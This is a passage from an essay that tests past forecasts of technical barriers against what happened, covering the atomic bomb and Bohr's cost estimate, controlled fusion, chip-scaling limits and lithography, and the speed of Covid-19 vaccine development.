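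The optimists hadn't foreseen fission either. According to Badash and colleagues, all the hopeful forecasts relied on making known processes more efficient. Such forecasts had appeared since 1903, when the press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Anyone who believed them would have been disappointed for more than thirty years. Szilard came closest, but he gave up on his patent a few weeks before he learned he was right.

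One of Rutherford's other arguments does prove too much. He told a friend that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Frisch reasoned similarly in 1939, when he took the existence of uranium deposits as a sign that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. By that reasoning nobody could build a steam engine, since none has ever formed naturally. The premise that no chain reaction had occurred in nature was also false, since French scientists found in 1972 that uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a slow one about two billion years ago.

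### Bohr and the cost of uranium-235

Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about 1% heavier. A bomb seemed to require nearly pure uranium-235, and nobody had ever separated more than a trace of it.

That spring Bohr discussed the problem with a few colleagues at Princeton. Wheeler, who was there, recalled in a 1996 interview, *Bohr in America*, that Bohr said a bomb could be made, but that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make it". (Wheeler dated the conversation to 16 March, while Badash and colleagues put it on 16 April.) In a more famous version, Bohr says that the United States would have to turn itself into one huge factory, and remarks during the war that it has done so. Both versions are claims about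 the effort required. At a physics meeting at the end of April, Bohr insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 was possible in theory and could destroy everything for miles around.

He was right about the budgets of 1939. The US Navy offered $1,500 for research on fission. The Union Carbide and Carbon Company refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. The first substantial federal money, in early 1940, was $6,000, and the final bill was more than 300,000 times as large.

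Others doubted the physics as well as the cost. When Szilard proposed keeping the research secret in February 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a recent book about the dangers of AI, says Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by "remote" he meant 10%. Fermi's doubt was therefore a careful estimate of probability, which the success of the bomb doesn't refute. He later ran the experiment that produced the first chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942.

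### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, hesitated in June 1939 before publishing a paper on how much material a chain reaction needs. He went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium looked very unlikely and separating enough uranium-235 looked improbable. Early in 1940 Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, asked him what would happen if someone gave them a quantity of pure uranium-235.

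Physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium, mostly because they were considering ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235. By Frisch's account they stared at each other and realised that a bomb "might after all be possible". They set out their reasoning in a memorandum for the British government that spring.

The smaller quantity mattered because separation was the expensive step, and its cost depends heavily on how much material the plant has to process. If a bomb needs a thousandth as much material, a plant that would have taken a thousand years can finish in one. The work was still enormous, but a rich country could now hope to complete it during the war. The memorandum revived British research, which had been in danger of ending, and encouraged the Americans. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, had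 told the New York Times in 1932 that he was afraid neutrons would be of no use to anyone. By the spring of 1941 he thought the bomb was inevitable and had started taking sleeping pills.

Bohr had therefore been right about the kind of barrier but had probably overestimated its size. There was also a way around it that nobody at Princeton could have known about in the spring of 1939. In 1940 and 1941 physicists found that uranium-238, the common form, turns into a new element, plutonium, after absorbing a neutron. Plutonium can also sustain a chain reaction, and ordinary chemical methods can separate it from uranium.

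### What the Manhattan Project cost

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army's Manhattan Project built both uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington, because nobody knew which route would work. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, three and a half years after the first approval and about six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

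The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 money. In its peak year, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output. Employment peaked at roughly 125,000 in the summer of 1944. Because turnover was high, far more people worked on the project at some point, about 500,000 according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

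The bomb took far less than the entire effort of the United States, so Bohr's phrase was an exaggeration. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of the country's output. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 trillion the country spent on the whole war. Wheeler thought Bohr had, if anything, been too cautious, since the bomb took three countries, the United States, Britain and Canada, but the shares of output and war spending are a better test of Bohr's phrase than the number of countries involved.

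Bohr was right that nobody would pay such a sum in normal times, and even in wartime nobody knowingly agreed to it at the start. The original estimate was about $148 million, a fifteenth of the final cost. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque for a project they knew almost nothing about. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone had predicted the two billion dollars. A critic who argues from cost is also predicting what people will be willing to pay, and a war can change that within months.

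War alone was not enough to produce an atomic bomb. When it broke out, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted to fission, but it never built a bomb. The United States, which had the largest economy and was out of reach of enemy bombers, was the first to overcome the industrial barrier Bohr had described. The Soviet Union did not overcome it until 1949.

The American government could also have spent all the money and got nothing. David Hawkins, the wartime historian of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that in the middle of 1944 no experimental result gave good reason to think a plutonium bomb could be made. The physicist Emilio Segrè said that all the committees and plans would have come to nothing if a few measured properties of nuclei had differed by a factor of two. Reed quotes both. The Manhattan Project is famous because it worked, which weakens it as evidence that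 enough money can overcome any barrier.

### Controlled fusion

Physicists hoped to repeat this success with fusion, which joins light nuclei together instead of splitting heavy ones. In October 1955 Scientific American reported a surprise from a United Nations conference in Geneva, where its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, had predicted that people would get energy from controlled fusion within twenty years. Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme, was also confident. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes his hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two". (ITER is an international project that is building an experimental fusion reactor in France.)

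Bhabha's twenty-year forecast for controlled fusion expired in 1975. Nuclei all carry positive charge and repel each other, so fusing them on Earth takes temperatures of around a hundred million degrees or more. The hot gas, called a *plasma*, has to stay dense enough for long enough to release more energy than it took to heat. A reactor must also withstand bombardment by neutrons and produce its own tritium, a form of hydrogen that is very scarce in nature. Bhabha admitted that the technical problems were formidable but pointed out that no known science ruled controlled fusion out, which is a weak reason to expect it within twenty years.

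In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to fuse hydrogen. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy and the fusion released 3.15. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than reached its target. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility got back only about 1% of what it used. Later shots have released several times the energy the lasers delivered, but that is still only a few per cent of what the facility draws. Rutherford and two colleagues had the same problem in 1934, when they fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen and put in more energy than they got out.

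As of late 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to start supplying Microsoft in 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has announced a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. ITER's managers said in 2024 that the reactor would not begin running on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

Money explains part of the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal spending on all energy technology research peaked at about 0.1% of national output, a quarter of the bomb's share, and fusion received only part of that. In 1976 the American energy research agency published a plan with several levels of fusion funding. The lowest level would never lead to a working reactor, and actual spending later fell below it. Advocates can fairly say that nobody has tried the wartime approach with fusion.

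It is less clear that the wartime approach would have worked for fusion. By the time the large sums arrived in 1942, physicists had measured the neutrons from fission and had good reason to think that enough of the right material would sustain a chain reaction. Much of the remaining work was producing that material, which a government can speed up by building more plants. Fusion researchers in the 1950s, however, didn't yet know how a hot plasma behaves in a magnetic field. It turned out to leak and become unstable in ways that took decades to understand. More money would have paid for more experiments, but nobody can say how many they needed.

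The two projects also had different customers. The Manhattan Project's only customer was a government at war, which wanted a few bombs and didn't mind what they cost. A fusion plant has to run for decades and sell power more cheaply than its rivals. That has been hard even for fission plants, whose promoters once said their electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Fusion came quickly when it had a military customer. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before Bhabha made his prediction.

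## Computer chips and their predicted limits

The atomic bomb gives us only a few forecasts to test, but computer chips give us many, because engineers have warned since at least 1962 that chip makers would soon be unable to make transistors any smaller. Many of these forecasts named a size, so they are easy to check, and most were wrong. People who distrust barrier arguments therefore like to cite chips. But processor clock speeds did stop rising in the mid-2000s, as predicted, and the barriers that chip makers overcame were steadily more expensive to overcome.

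### What Moore's law says

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, mostly transistors, which are tiny switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but beyond a certain number too many chips are defective. In 1965 the best number was about 50. Moore said that this number had doubled roughly every year and would probably keep doubling at that rate for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

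Ten years later Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded, and the forecast had held up well. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then argued that the pace was about to slow. He split the growth since 1959 into three parts:

65,000 ≈ 20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverness).

Moore used "cleverness" to mean designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips already wasted almost none, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people now usually call Moore's law.

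Moore's 1975 argument is itself a good barrier argument. He identified the source of progress that was running out, estimated how much of it remained, and concluded that growth would slow but continue. In Moore (1995), *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he found that the slowdown had begun immediately, five years earlier than he had predicted. He had been counting on new Intel memory chips that never reached the market.

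The two-year rule has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling every 2.04 years. Part of that growth came from larger chips. Transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.7 years over the same period.

### Two limits on the transistor

Wallmark and Marcus (1962), in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, claimed to have found an absolute lower limit to the size of a device. They considered a computer with 100,000 components that had to run for a month between failures, and concluded that each device must measure at least about 10 micrometres in every direction, roughly a seventh of the thickness of a human hair. They argued that a very small device might by chance contain too many or too few of the impurity atoms that give silicon its electrical properties.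 They also argued that manufacturing methods limited how fine the details could be, that tightly packed devices would overheat, and that cosmic rays would disrupt them.

By 1975 chips had lines 5 micrometres wide, and Moore saw no basic problem until lines reached a micrometre or less. The effects that Wallmark and Marcus described were real, but they became serious at much smaller sizes than the two had calculated. Radiation did cause trouble in the late 1970s, when particles from the packaging material began to corrupt memory chips. This put an end to the Intel memories that Moore had been counting on. Manufacturers responded with purer materials and error-correcting codes, which store extra bits. Such codes are a form of redundancy, which Wallmark and Marcus had recommended as a way past their limit.

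Ten years after Wallmark and Marcus, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology made a more careful calculation for the type of transistor that now dominates. In these transistors, a voltage on a gate lets current flow along a channel between two terminals, and a thin layer of oxide separates the gate from the silicon. A zone without free charges surrounds each terminal. If the channel is too short, the two zones meet and current flows even when the transistor should be off. A designer can shrink the zones by adding impurities to the silicon, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to work, and a field that is too strong destroys the oxide. The oxide also can't be thinner than about 5 nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre), because electrons would leak through it. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (1972), Hoeneisen and Mead concluded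 that the channel had to be at least about 0.4 micrometres long in a chip running at 2 volts, and 0.15 micrometres in the most extreme case. They expected the industry to reach the limit within a decade if it continued at the same pace.

The industry took more than two decades to reach 0.4 micrometres, and then went well past 0.15, partly by using thinner oxide than Hoeneisen and Mead had thought usable. A calculation in the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, which draws on work from 1995, assumed 3 nanometres of oxide and put the shortest channel at about 0.1 micrometres. Manufacturers later got the oxide down to about 1.2 nanometres, only a few atoms thick, and by then the leakage was severe. In 2007 Intel got around the problem by replacing the oxide with a hafnium-based insulator, which can be thicker and still let the gate control the channel. Hoeneisen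 and Mead had allowed for such a change by stating that their limits applied only to transistors "as we know them today".

In Courtland's *Q&A*, an interview for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law, Mead recalled that the limit in the 1972 paper was about a hundred times smaller than anybody had thought possible, and that people then began to take seriously how far there was to go. The paper encouraged the industry, so it is a mistake to list it among the failed prophecies of doom.

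### The end of optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits with light. In this process, *optical lithography*, a machine projects a pattern onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature it can print is

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and k depends on the coating and on how well the manufacturer controls the process.

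*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes how experts in the late 1970s used this formula to predict that light would soon be too coarse to print smaller chip features. They took k to be 1 and the aperture to be at most 0.167, and thought wavelengths shorter than about 0.24 micrometres would be hard to use. These values give a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

The figure for the aperture came from a second formula, which gives the depth over which the image stays sharp as 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture². A wider lens therefore gives a smaller depth. Manufacturers wanted this depth to be three times the size of the smallest feature. With k equal to 1, the depth divided by the feature size is 0.5 ÷ aperture, so a ratio of three requires an aperture of 0.167. The mirrors in the leading machines of the time also could not easily go beyond that value.

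The assumptions about the aperture and k had both failed by the early 1990s. Machines with glass lenses replaced those with mirrors, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon made much better lenses than expected. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus only about equal to the feature size. Better coatings and tighter control brought k down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts had moved the predicted limit to about 0.2 micrometres, which also turned out to be wrong.

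| | Wavelength (micrometres) | Aperture | k | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit predicted in the late 1970s | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Best machines using ordinary ultraviolet light | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.039 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | 0.0135 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

The best machines using ordinary ultraviolet light print features 37 times smaller than the predicted limit. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.2. The larger aperture, achieved partly by putting water between the lens and the silicon, accounts for a factor of 8, and the lower k for nearly 4. The forecasters used a correct law of optics but assumed that lenses and factories would not improve. Manufacturers could print even smaller features by exposing each layer several times with different patterns. Flagello reports in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories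 were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength.

By Henderson's account, IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on printing chips with X-rays, which were expected to replace light once it reached its limit. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away.

In 1995, Moore told lithographers he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that some people, himself included, had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought this time there were fundamental problems with materials. Manufacturers reached 0.18 micrometres in 1999 and relied on conventional optics for almost two more decades.

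### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Moore worried that almost everything absorbs light of very short wavelengths. This became the central difficulty of extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Both air and glass absorb such light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon but still absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it. After ten mirrors, less than 3% is left, so the source has to be extremely bright.

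Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, first presented an image made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1986, to a sceptical audience. American laboratories took up the work, and in 1997 Intel and other chip companies formed a consortium to pay for research at three US national laboratories. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first two prototypes to research centres in 2006. EUV's backers had expected to use it for the "45-nanometre" generation of chips, which arrived in 2007, but the light source was far too weak to process the more than a hundred wafers an hour that a factory needs to justify the cost of the machine.

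Conventional optics meanwhile needed more and more exposures for each layer. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead*, written while EUV was still in development, dated the law's decline to when manufacturers started needing double exposures. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC bought shares in ASML and committed about €1.4 billion to its research. ASML then bought the company that made the light source. In the design that finally worked, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light.

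Samsung announced production with EUV in October 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019, about 33 years after Kinoshita's first image. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on the research. Each machine costs well over €100 million, and the latest version, which has a larger aperture, costs about €350 million.

EUV is a good example of a technical barrier that was overcome, though not quickly. A sceptic who said in 1997 that EUV would not be in factories within twenty years would have been right. Chip makers still kept up most of their pace of progress, because the older method improved far more than expected.

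### Heat and clock speed

Moore also asked in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip. He answered that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked this out in detail in 1974, and engineers call the result *Dennard scaling*.

Suppose a manufacturer multiplies every length in a transistor by 0.7, and the voltage too. The transistor's area falls to 0.49 of what it was. Its capacitance, meaning the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7, and it can switch 1/0.7 times as often. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so

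new power ÷ old power = 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49.

When a transistor's voltage falls in proportion to its length and width, its power use and area fall by the same factor. The chip can then hold twice as many transistors, running about 40% faster, without getting hotter. But if the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per unit of area doubles.

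The voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to get across. Iwai (2009) explains in *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* that at room temperature this leakage can grow as much as tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 100 millivolts can therefore multiply the leakage by about 2,000. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it.

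Manufacturers had never followed Dennard's recipe strictly. Iwai estimates that from 1970 to 2000 the main dimensions shrank a hundredfold, while the voltage fell only tenfold. Clock frequency rose a thousandfold and power consumption 100,000-fold. Taur (2002) warned in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* that processors' power use would rise steeply below the 100-nanometre generation. The industry passed that size within about two years, and his warning proved correct. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3 gigahertz, or three billion cycles a second.

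The people who extended the trend in clock speeds were wrong. According to Iwai, the industry's 2008 roadmap still projected that the fastest parts of a chip would reach 6.3 gigahertz in 2011. If clock speeds had kept rising a thousandfold every thirty years after 2005, they would now be several hundred gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors on sale reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

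Manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, and later to build chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. This works well for graphics and for training neural networks, but it helps much less with programs whose steps have to happen in order.

### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that keeping up the doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper roughly estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending on semiconductors by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, the productivity of each researcher halved about every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, the paper found a slower decline, with productivity halving every 13 years, as the Foundation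 for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) notes.

Optimists and sceptics can both cite the 18-fold increase in the number of people needed to make the same proportional progress. An optimist can point out that the doubling continued for more than forty years, and that the industry found the people to deal with each barrier that appeared. A sceptic can answer that no industry can multiply its researchers forever. The sceptic must be right eventually, but this argument doesn't establish when, because that depends on how much customers will pay for the next step.

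Moore had the same worry in 1995. A lithography machine had cost Intel about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. He calculated that if the industry's sales kept growing on trend to pay for such machines, sales would reach 10% of world output by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that money would determine the pace of progress. He was right that sales could not keep growing that fast. In 2024 they were about $630 billion, a little over 0.5% of world output. But the industry still earned enough to pay for three more decades of smaller transistors.

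### The record up to 2026

TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, though the important parts of their transistors are several times larger than that. The gate now surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage. In 2009, Iwai expected such a design. He also expected gates to shrink to about 5 nanometres between 2020 and 2030 before leakage prevented further shrinking. That now looks too optimistic. In the projections of the 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, compiled by engineers from the industry and universities, gates level off at about 12 nanometres around 2028. Later gains come largely from stacking components on top of each other, as makers of flash memory already do with hundreds of layers.

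Progress has also become uneven. TSMC's basic memory cell did not shrink between its 5-nanometre generation and the main version of its 3-nanometre generation, though it shrank again in the 2-nanometre generation. In 2025 the company said it would not use ASML's €350 million machines for the generation it plans to introduce in 2028. Engineers disagree about whether the cost per transistor, which was Moore's original subject, is still falling.

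### "They said that last time"

Anyone who predicts the end of Moore's law today will be told that people have predicted it for sixty years. That is a fair reason to check whether the new forecast is based on the assumption that some current method is permanent, as the 1970s forecasts about lenses were. But the earlier failed forecasts all concern one industry, whose experts shared many assumptions, so they count for less than the same number of failures in unrelated fields. The industry was also unusually well funded. Mead told Courtland that Moore's law is really about people's belief in the future, because engineers won't put in the effort unless they expect it to succeed.

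The reply also gets weaker as transistors get smaller. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres. Wallmark and Marcus's limit of 10 micrometres was about 18,000 times that length, so engineers could halve it fourteen times before they reached a single repeat. A gate of 12 nanometres is about 22 repeats long, so they could halve it only four times. Stacking transistors in layers can still fit more on a chip after that, but the heat from those layers has to escape.

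If there is a smallest workable transistor, people can predict the end of transistor shrinking too early any number of times, and the reply "they said that last time" will be right each time. The reply will be wrong about the first forecast that gets the limit right, and the earlier failures won't show which forecast that is. Someone who used the reply against Taur in 2002 would have been wrong about clock speeds within three years.

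## Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

In the spring of 2020, people who doubted that a Covid-19 vaccine would come soon argued mainly from how long each stage of vaccine development usually takes, and used those times to estimate a date. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence and well before most vaccine experts had expected. But researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still don't have one.

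### The usual ten years

Vaccine developers normally work one stage at a time. They choose a target, usually a protein on the surface of the germ, and design a vaccine that prompts the immune system to recognise it. They test the vaccine in cells and animals, and then in people. Phase 1 trials test safety in fewer than a hundred healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials settle the dose and look for an immune response in up to several hundred people. Phase 3 trials test in thousands whether the vaccine prevents the disease. A regulator then reviews the results, and the company produces the vaccine in bulk and ships it.

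In *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a forecast for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) gave the usual length of each stage and asked experts how long it would take for Covid-19. The last column of the table gives the times for Moderna's vaccine.

| Stage | Usual time, simple vaccine | Experts' forecast for Covid-19 (optimistic / most likely / pessimistic) | Moderna's vaccine |
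|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 3.3 years | 3 / 6 / 12 months | 2 months |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 3.8 years | 5 / 9 / 14 months | a little over 4 months before Phase 3 began |
| Phase 3 | 2.3 years | 3 / 9 / 18 months | under 4 months to first results |
| Regulator's review | no figure | 1 / 3 / 6 months | under 3 weeks, for emergency use |
| Total | 9.4 years | 12 / 27 / 50 months | about 11 months |

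The optimistic figures for each stage add up to twelve months, but that total requires every stage to go well, which is much less likely than any one stage going well. A complex vaccine usually takes nearly thirteen years. Neither total includes building a factory, which can take another five years. *The race for a coronavirus vaccine*, a chart from the HIV prevention campaign group AVAC, showed a Covid-19 vaccine arriving in May 2036 on the conventional timeline.

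Before Covid-19, the mumps vaccine was the fastest ever developed. It took four years to go from collecting virus samples to a licence in 1967, according to National Geographic's *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year*. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as the start of development. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* says the Ebola vaccine took about 27 years, while *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* says five. The longer figure presumably starts from early research, and the shorter one from the 2014 epidemic, when governments began to speed up the work.

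### Forecasts made in 2020

American officials such as Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, said in the spring that a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months. Many specialists thought this was optimistic. Peter Hotez, who develops vaccines at Baylor College of Medicine, told National Geographic that such speed would be "absolutely unprecedented". Barney Graham, whose government laboratory was helping Moderna, told Discover, in *The time of trials waiting for a coronavirus vaccine*, that he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years. But the experts Jacobson (2020) consulted that April for *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine* thought 12 to 18 months was plausible, and saw nothing about this virus that made it especially hard to vaccinate against.

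The best-known list of barriers was *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* (Thompson, 2020), published in the New York Times on 30 April. Thompson pointed out that fewer than 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, that nobody had ever released a coronavirus vaccine or an RNA vaccine for humans, that vaccine factories take about five years to build, and that approval usually takes a full year. Robert van Exan, a cell biologist with decades in the vaccine industry, told him not to expect a vaccine before 2021 or 2022, and called even that "very optimistic". Vijay Samant, who had run vaccine manufacturing at Merck, called the manufacturing task "insurmountable".

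People now cite Thompson's article as an example of failed pessimism but, as with Newcomb, leave out the qualifications. A year later, the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that Thompson had concluded that a vaccine within 12 to 18 months was virtually impossible. Thompson did write that a vaccine "probably won't arrive any time soon". But he spent most of the article on ways to speed up the process, and he said that researchers might produce a vaccine in 12 to 18 months and essential workers might get emergency doses before the end of the year.

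Surveys are a fairer test because they record what many experts thought. In late June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked 28 vaccine specialists, mostly Canadian academics, for their soonest, best and latest estimates of three events. McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* gives the averages:

| Event | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
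|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| People at highest risk in the US or Canada can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
| The general public there can get one | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 in the US |

All three events came before the experts' average "soonest" date. This is closer to one surprise than three, because an early trial result brings the other dates forward. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would receive the US regulator's most serious safety warning, but neither happened.

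The Center for Global Development's later forecast, published in October, was no more accurate. McDonnell and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and used their answers in a model that simulated the progress of every known candidate thousands of times. The model gave less than a 2% chance that a leading regulator would approve a vaccine in 2020, and a 50% chance by the end of April 2021. The forecast excluded emergency authorisations but counted conditional approvals, so it was contradicted when the European Union conditionally approved the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 21 December 2020. The interviewers had shown each expert the historical figures and asked for adjustments, because people usually estimate better that way. Here, that method may have kept the experts' estimates too close to the usual pace.

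The experts also expected the first vaccines to cut the risk of infection by about 61% on average. The early trials found about 95% efficacy against illness, but protection against infection turned out to be weaker, especially once new variants spread. Most of the experts correctly predicted that the first vaccines would not end the pandemic on their own.

Some optimists were also wrong. Zimmer, Sheikh and Weiland (2020) reported in May that Oxford University researchers thought they could have a vaccine ready for emergency use by September. British regulators authorised it on 30 December.

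### How developers saved the time

Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public, as *We had the vaccine the whole time* recounts. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow these instructions to build the spike protein that the virus uses to enter them, and the immune system learns to attack that protein. A company that can deliver mRNA into cells can target a new virus by changing the mRNA sequence, without growing the virus.

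This was possible because researchers had already solved the hard problems. They had worked on mRNA for decades, and had learned from SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, that vaccines should target the spike protein. In 2013 Graham's group found how to hold a similar protein, from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), in the shape it has before it enters a cell. Graham and others later did the same for coronavirus spikes, and both Moderna and Pfizer used the method. The eleven months therefore don't include the years spent inventing these methods.

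The trials went faster because companies overlapped them. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and some did animal studies alongside human trials. They still collected early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials.

Companies normally work in sequence partly to save money, as two of them told GAO. Sequential work takes the sum of the times of all the stages, while fully parallel work takes only as long as the longest stage. But anyone who works in parallel pays for later stages that may turn out to be useless. By the historical rates that McDonnell and colleagues give, the chance that a simple vaccine entering Phase 1 gets through Phase 3 is

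0.70 × 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 22%.

A company that builds a factory at the start of Phase 1 will waste it about 78% of the time, so for an ordinary vaccine it makes sense to wait. In 2020, however, a few months' delay cost the world far more than a factory.

The American government took on much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments announced in May 2020. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion, less than 1% of the relief package of more than $2 trillion that Congress had passed in March. As with the atomic bomb, an emergency had made the government willing to spend more. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for nearly $2 billion if the vaccine worked.

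Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, which used three technologies. If each had a 22% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.78⁶, or about 77%. McDonnell and colleagues' fuller model, which allowed for similar vaccines failing together, gave 78%. The main weakness in citing the failure rate of clinical trials as a barrier is that, although most candidates fail, the world needed only a few to succeed, and in April 2020 Thompson counted 95 in development.

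The pandemic itself shortened the Phase 3 trials. Researchers don't normally infect volunteers on purpose, so they give half of them a placebo and wait for people to fall ill. Roughly,

waiting time = cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month).

Suppose a trial needs 150 cases and has 20,000 people on placebo. If 0.5% of them fall ill each month, the trial reaches 150 cases in a month and a half. If the disease is ten times rarer, it takes fifteen months. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants and ended its main count at 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were the same size, the efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Money can pay for more volunteers, but it could not have raised the infection rate. Thompson had warned that this stage could be slow if the pandemic subsided, which it did not.

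Companies started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, often in converted factories. The government gave them priority for supplies, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and lent 16 military staff to two plants for quality control. mRNA also helped, because manufacturers don't have to grow it in eggs or vats of living cells.

Thompson had written that nobody could fast-track approval. Pfizer applied to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on 20 November and got an emergency authorisation on 11 December. The FDA gave full approval the following August. It saved time partly by working faster and partly by allowing the vaccine's use before anyone knew how long protection would last.

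### What stayed slow

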